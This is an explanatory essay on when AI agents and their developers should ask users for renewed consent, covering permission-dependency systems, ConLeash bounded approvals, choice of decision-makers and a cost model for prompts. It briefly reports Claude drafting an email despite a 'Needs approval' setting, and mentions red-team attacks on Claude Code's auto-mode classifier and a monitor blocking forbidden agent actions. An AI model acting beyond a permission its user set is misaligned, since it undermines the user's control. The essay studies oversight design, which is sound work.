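A request can be shorter if the system knows which part of the old approval the change affects. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records how permissions and facts depend on each other. When one of them changes, the system cancels only what depends on it.

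In one example, an agent books flights for passengers A and B. The user changes B's travel date, and the new flight costs $120, which is over the user's $100 limit. The system keeps the approval for A, shows the user the new price and the $20 excess, and asks only whether to raise the limit for B. If the booking broke a business rule the user can't waive, the system would block it without asking, since the user's answer couldn't change the outcome.

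The system improved safety for three models on airline and retail tasks, but these were benchmark tests, so they don't show whether people read a shorter question more carefully. A developer also has to specify the dependencies in advance. For the mailbox assistant, moving the mail tools to a new host could suspend access to mail but not to a separately hosted calendar tool.

### A way to decline

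A request doesn't offer much choice if refusing it means losing the whole product. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, lets account owners refuse an installed app's request for more permissions. The app keeps its existing permissions, though it may not work as expected. When the hosting company Fly.io made such a request, it said in *Updated permissions for our GitHub app for our PaaS* that it needed the permissions for new features and that users could ignore the email "until later (or forever)".

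Refusing an added function is simple, because the old functions can continue without it. Refusing a new model is harder, since the developer can offer the old one only until the laboratory retires it. The developer should then include the retirement date in the request. If the old model is already gone, the developer should admit that the only choices are to accept the new model or disconnect the assistant.

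People also need a way to change their minds later. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. Commercial agents generally did better but had gaps. The paper's tests in May and June 2026 found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a folder permission from an old session.

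### ConLeash: asking only outside an approved bound

ConLeash, which Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, introduced in May, tries to reduce the number of prompts without giving an agent unlimited permission. It sits between the agent and its MCP servers and checks each tool call:

1. The user can set fixed limits in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients". A language model translates them into formal rules.
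2. When the agent calls a tool, a language model sorts the call by four features: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting.
3. A conventional program compares the call with the fixed limits and with the bounds the user has already approved. If the call breaks a fixed limit, ConLeash blocks it, whatever else the user has approved.
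4. If all four features fall within an approved bound, the call goes ahead without a prompt.
5. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers bounds of different widths, such as one file or the whole folder. If the user chooses "always allow", the chosen bound applies to later calls.

If a user lets an agent search one folder of sales documents, the agent can search that folder again without a prompt. ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent tries to search the user's home directory or delete a sales document. It also tracks sensitive data, so if the agent compresses a private file and tries to email the archive to an outsider, ConLeash still treats the contents as sensitive and blocks the email under the fixed limit above.

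Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with an ordinary dialog offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" in a study of 16 people. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of tool calls, so these passed without a new prompt. Participants chose "always allow" in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary dialog. With ConLeash, this choice always applied only within a stated bound, while in the ordinary dialog it gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

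Before the tasks began, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Yet they rarely chose it in the ordinary dialog during the study, perhaps because a researcher was watching over a video call. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. With so few participants, these percentages are uncertain, and the behavioural results show which options people chose, not whether they refused more harmful calls.

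The technical tests are larger but have a different weakness. ConLeash made the correct decision on 98.2 percent of steps in 984 simulated tasks, but Li and colleagues had derived the answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The score therefore measures how consistently ConLeash follows its rules, not whether users would want its questions. In 50 real sessions from six developers, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 calls that went outside an earlier approval. Asking about each one would mean five to six prompts per session. Claude Code's auto mode stopped only six of the 291, but it judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether it goes beyond what the user approved.

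An approved bound is similar to Zhang and Zhang's effect ceiling, except that the user builds it up by answering questions during the work. ConLeash doesn't need anyone to report that the agent has changed. If a new model starts deleting files under an approval that covers only reading, ConLeash prompts the user, as it would have with the old model. But it is unlikely to detect when an unchanged tool moves to another company's server, because the four features describe the call and not who operates the tool. It also can't detect that a new model writes worse drafts within the same bound, or enforce an approval that lasts only for today.

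### Who can judge the change

A developer can send the question to the user or to somebody else. Each possible decision-maker can judge different things, and each decision leaves out somebody's consent. For the mailbox assistant, the choices look like this:

| Who decides | What they can judge | What they can't judge well | Whose consent is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Whether she wants a new function or recipient for her mail | The model's reliability and the server's security | The people who write to her |
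| Her administrator | Company policy, contracts and test results | What each employee would accept | The employees |
| An outside reviewer | Code, test performance and resistance to attack | What the employee wants from the assistant | The employee and her employer |
| An automated checker | Whether a change or action fits existing rules | Situations the rules did not foresee | Everyone who had no part in setting the rules |

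Jenkins and colleagues list four requirements for effective human oversight: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act and procedures to follow. The employee has authority over her own use of the assistant but often lacks the facts. An administrator comes closest to meeting all four requirements, provided the developer shares its test results.

Outside reviewers can find faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode with simulated attacks. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

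An automated checker can also block harmful actions without asking anyone. In their own tests, Hossain and colleagues had a monitor block requests that broke the user's limits or lacked evidence. Attacks in which one agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. They suggest that people decide the cases where the monitor lacks evidence. This would save people's attention for questions a program can't answer, although they may not have the missing evidence either.

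Passing difficult cases to a person also brings back careless approval. In Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions for a group of 44 participants and referred 10 of the actions to them. Those 10 included all seven that went beyond the user's instructions, but the participants approved those seven 46 percent of the time. A checker that asks the user about everything suspicious therefore blocks only the suspicious actions that the user rejects.

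Another kind of checker predicts what the user would answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports predictions that were 85.1 percent accurate overall, 94.4 percent when the system was confident, and 66.9 percent without the user's earlier choices. Even an accurate prediction isn't consent, because the user hasn't made the decision. If the model has changed, the user's earlier choices were also about a different agent.

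Users should at least know when a checker is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner set a Claude permission to "Needs approval" and found that Claude still created an email draft without asking. When they questioned it, Claude said it had inferred permission from their request. The inference may have been reasonable, but the label had led them to expect Claude to ask first.

Feeling in control is also poor evidence of being protected. Yan's participants reported similarly high control whether they approved every action, relied on a model's review or wrote their own rules, even though those who wrote rules allowed more excessive actions. The rule writers usually chose "ask", which only postponed the decision, so Yan suggests showing people how many prompts a rule would produce before they choose it.

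### When asking costs more than it saves

A simple rule can show when a request is worth making. It is only an illustration, and it treats consent purely as a way to prevent losses. Ask when

p × H × q > c

where *p* is the chance that the change is harmful, *H* is the loss if it goes ahead, *q* is the chance that the person catches the problem when asked, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful (p = 0.001), a harmful change causes a $10,000 loss, and each request costs $1 of the person's time. The expected loss without a request is $10 per change, so asking is worthwhile only if the person catches more than 10 percent of harmful changes. A request prevents $1.70 of expected loss if the person catches 17 percent, but only $0.50 if they catch 5 percent. Those two rates are the shares of dangerous commands that testers refused early and late in Anthropic's coding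 sessions. Nobody has measured the corresponding rates for changes to an agent.

Each request may also lower *q* for the next one. If a request reduces *q* by one percentage point for five later requests with the same expected loss, it costs another 0.01 × $10 × 5 = $0.50. People also refuse good updates by mistake. If one person in a hundred turns down a harmless update worth $50 to them, that adds about $0.50. The total cost is then $2, which is more than even the request worth $1.70 would gain.

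A clearer request can raise *q*, but it may also raise *c*. Hossain and colleagues' best prompt took about twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra time is easier to justify for a change that could cause a large loss than for a reworded tool description.

An automated check before the request lowers *p*. If it removed nine in ten harmful changes, the expected loss would fall from $10 to $1. Asking a person would then break even only if they caught every remaining problem. In the example, this is a good reason to rely on the check for routine changes and ask people only about changes that could cause unusually large losses.

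Asking less often doesn't always save time, however. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at chosen points along the way. The intermediate checks reduced completion time by 13.54 percent, because people caught errors before the agent built on them, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. A request before a new version starts work can have the same benefit if the person can recognise the problem at that point.

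The burden of a request also depends on what else the person has to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person's attention, with separate penalties for interrupting the person and for their time answering. They prove that agents can't always find the best order of questions by ranking each task on its own, because every question delays the others. Their coordinated method reduced penalties by 18 to 31 percent on average compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it includes the delay from extra questions but not the fatigue.

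An employee with ten assistants has the same problem, because each developer sees only its own requests. Her employer or the platform could set a shared limit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a related idea, giving an agent a budget of the user's attention for each task. A budget for re-consent would need exceptions for important changes, because a developer with ten trivial requests could otherwise use it up first.

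The result of the calculation also depends on who chooses the numbers. A developer loses customers when people ignore or refuse a request, while the user bears most of the loss from a harmful change. The developer therefore has a reason to underestimate *H*, so somebody else should check the estimate.

People are entitled to be asked for consent in some cases even if the calculation weighs against asking. Many Urban VPN users may have lost no money when the extension began collecting their AI chats, so *H* would have been close to zero for them. They were still entitled to decide whether a company could read and share those conversations. Under the GDPR, consent covers only the purposes a person agreed to, regardless of the expected loss. If people are likely to overlook such a request, the developer should cut less important prompts and make this one easier to notice.
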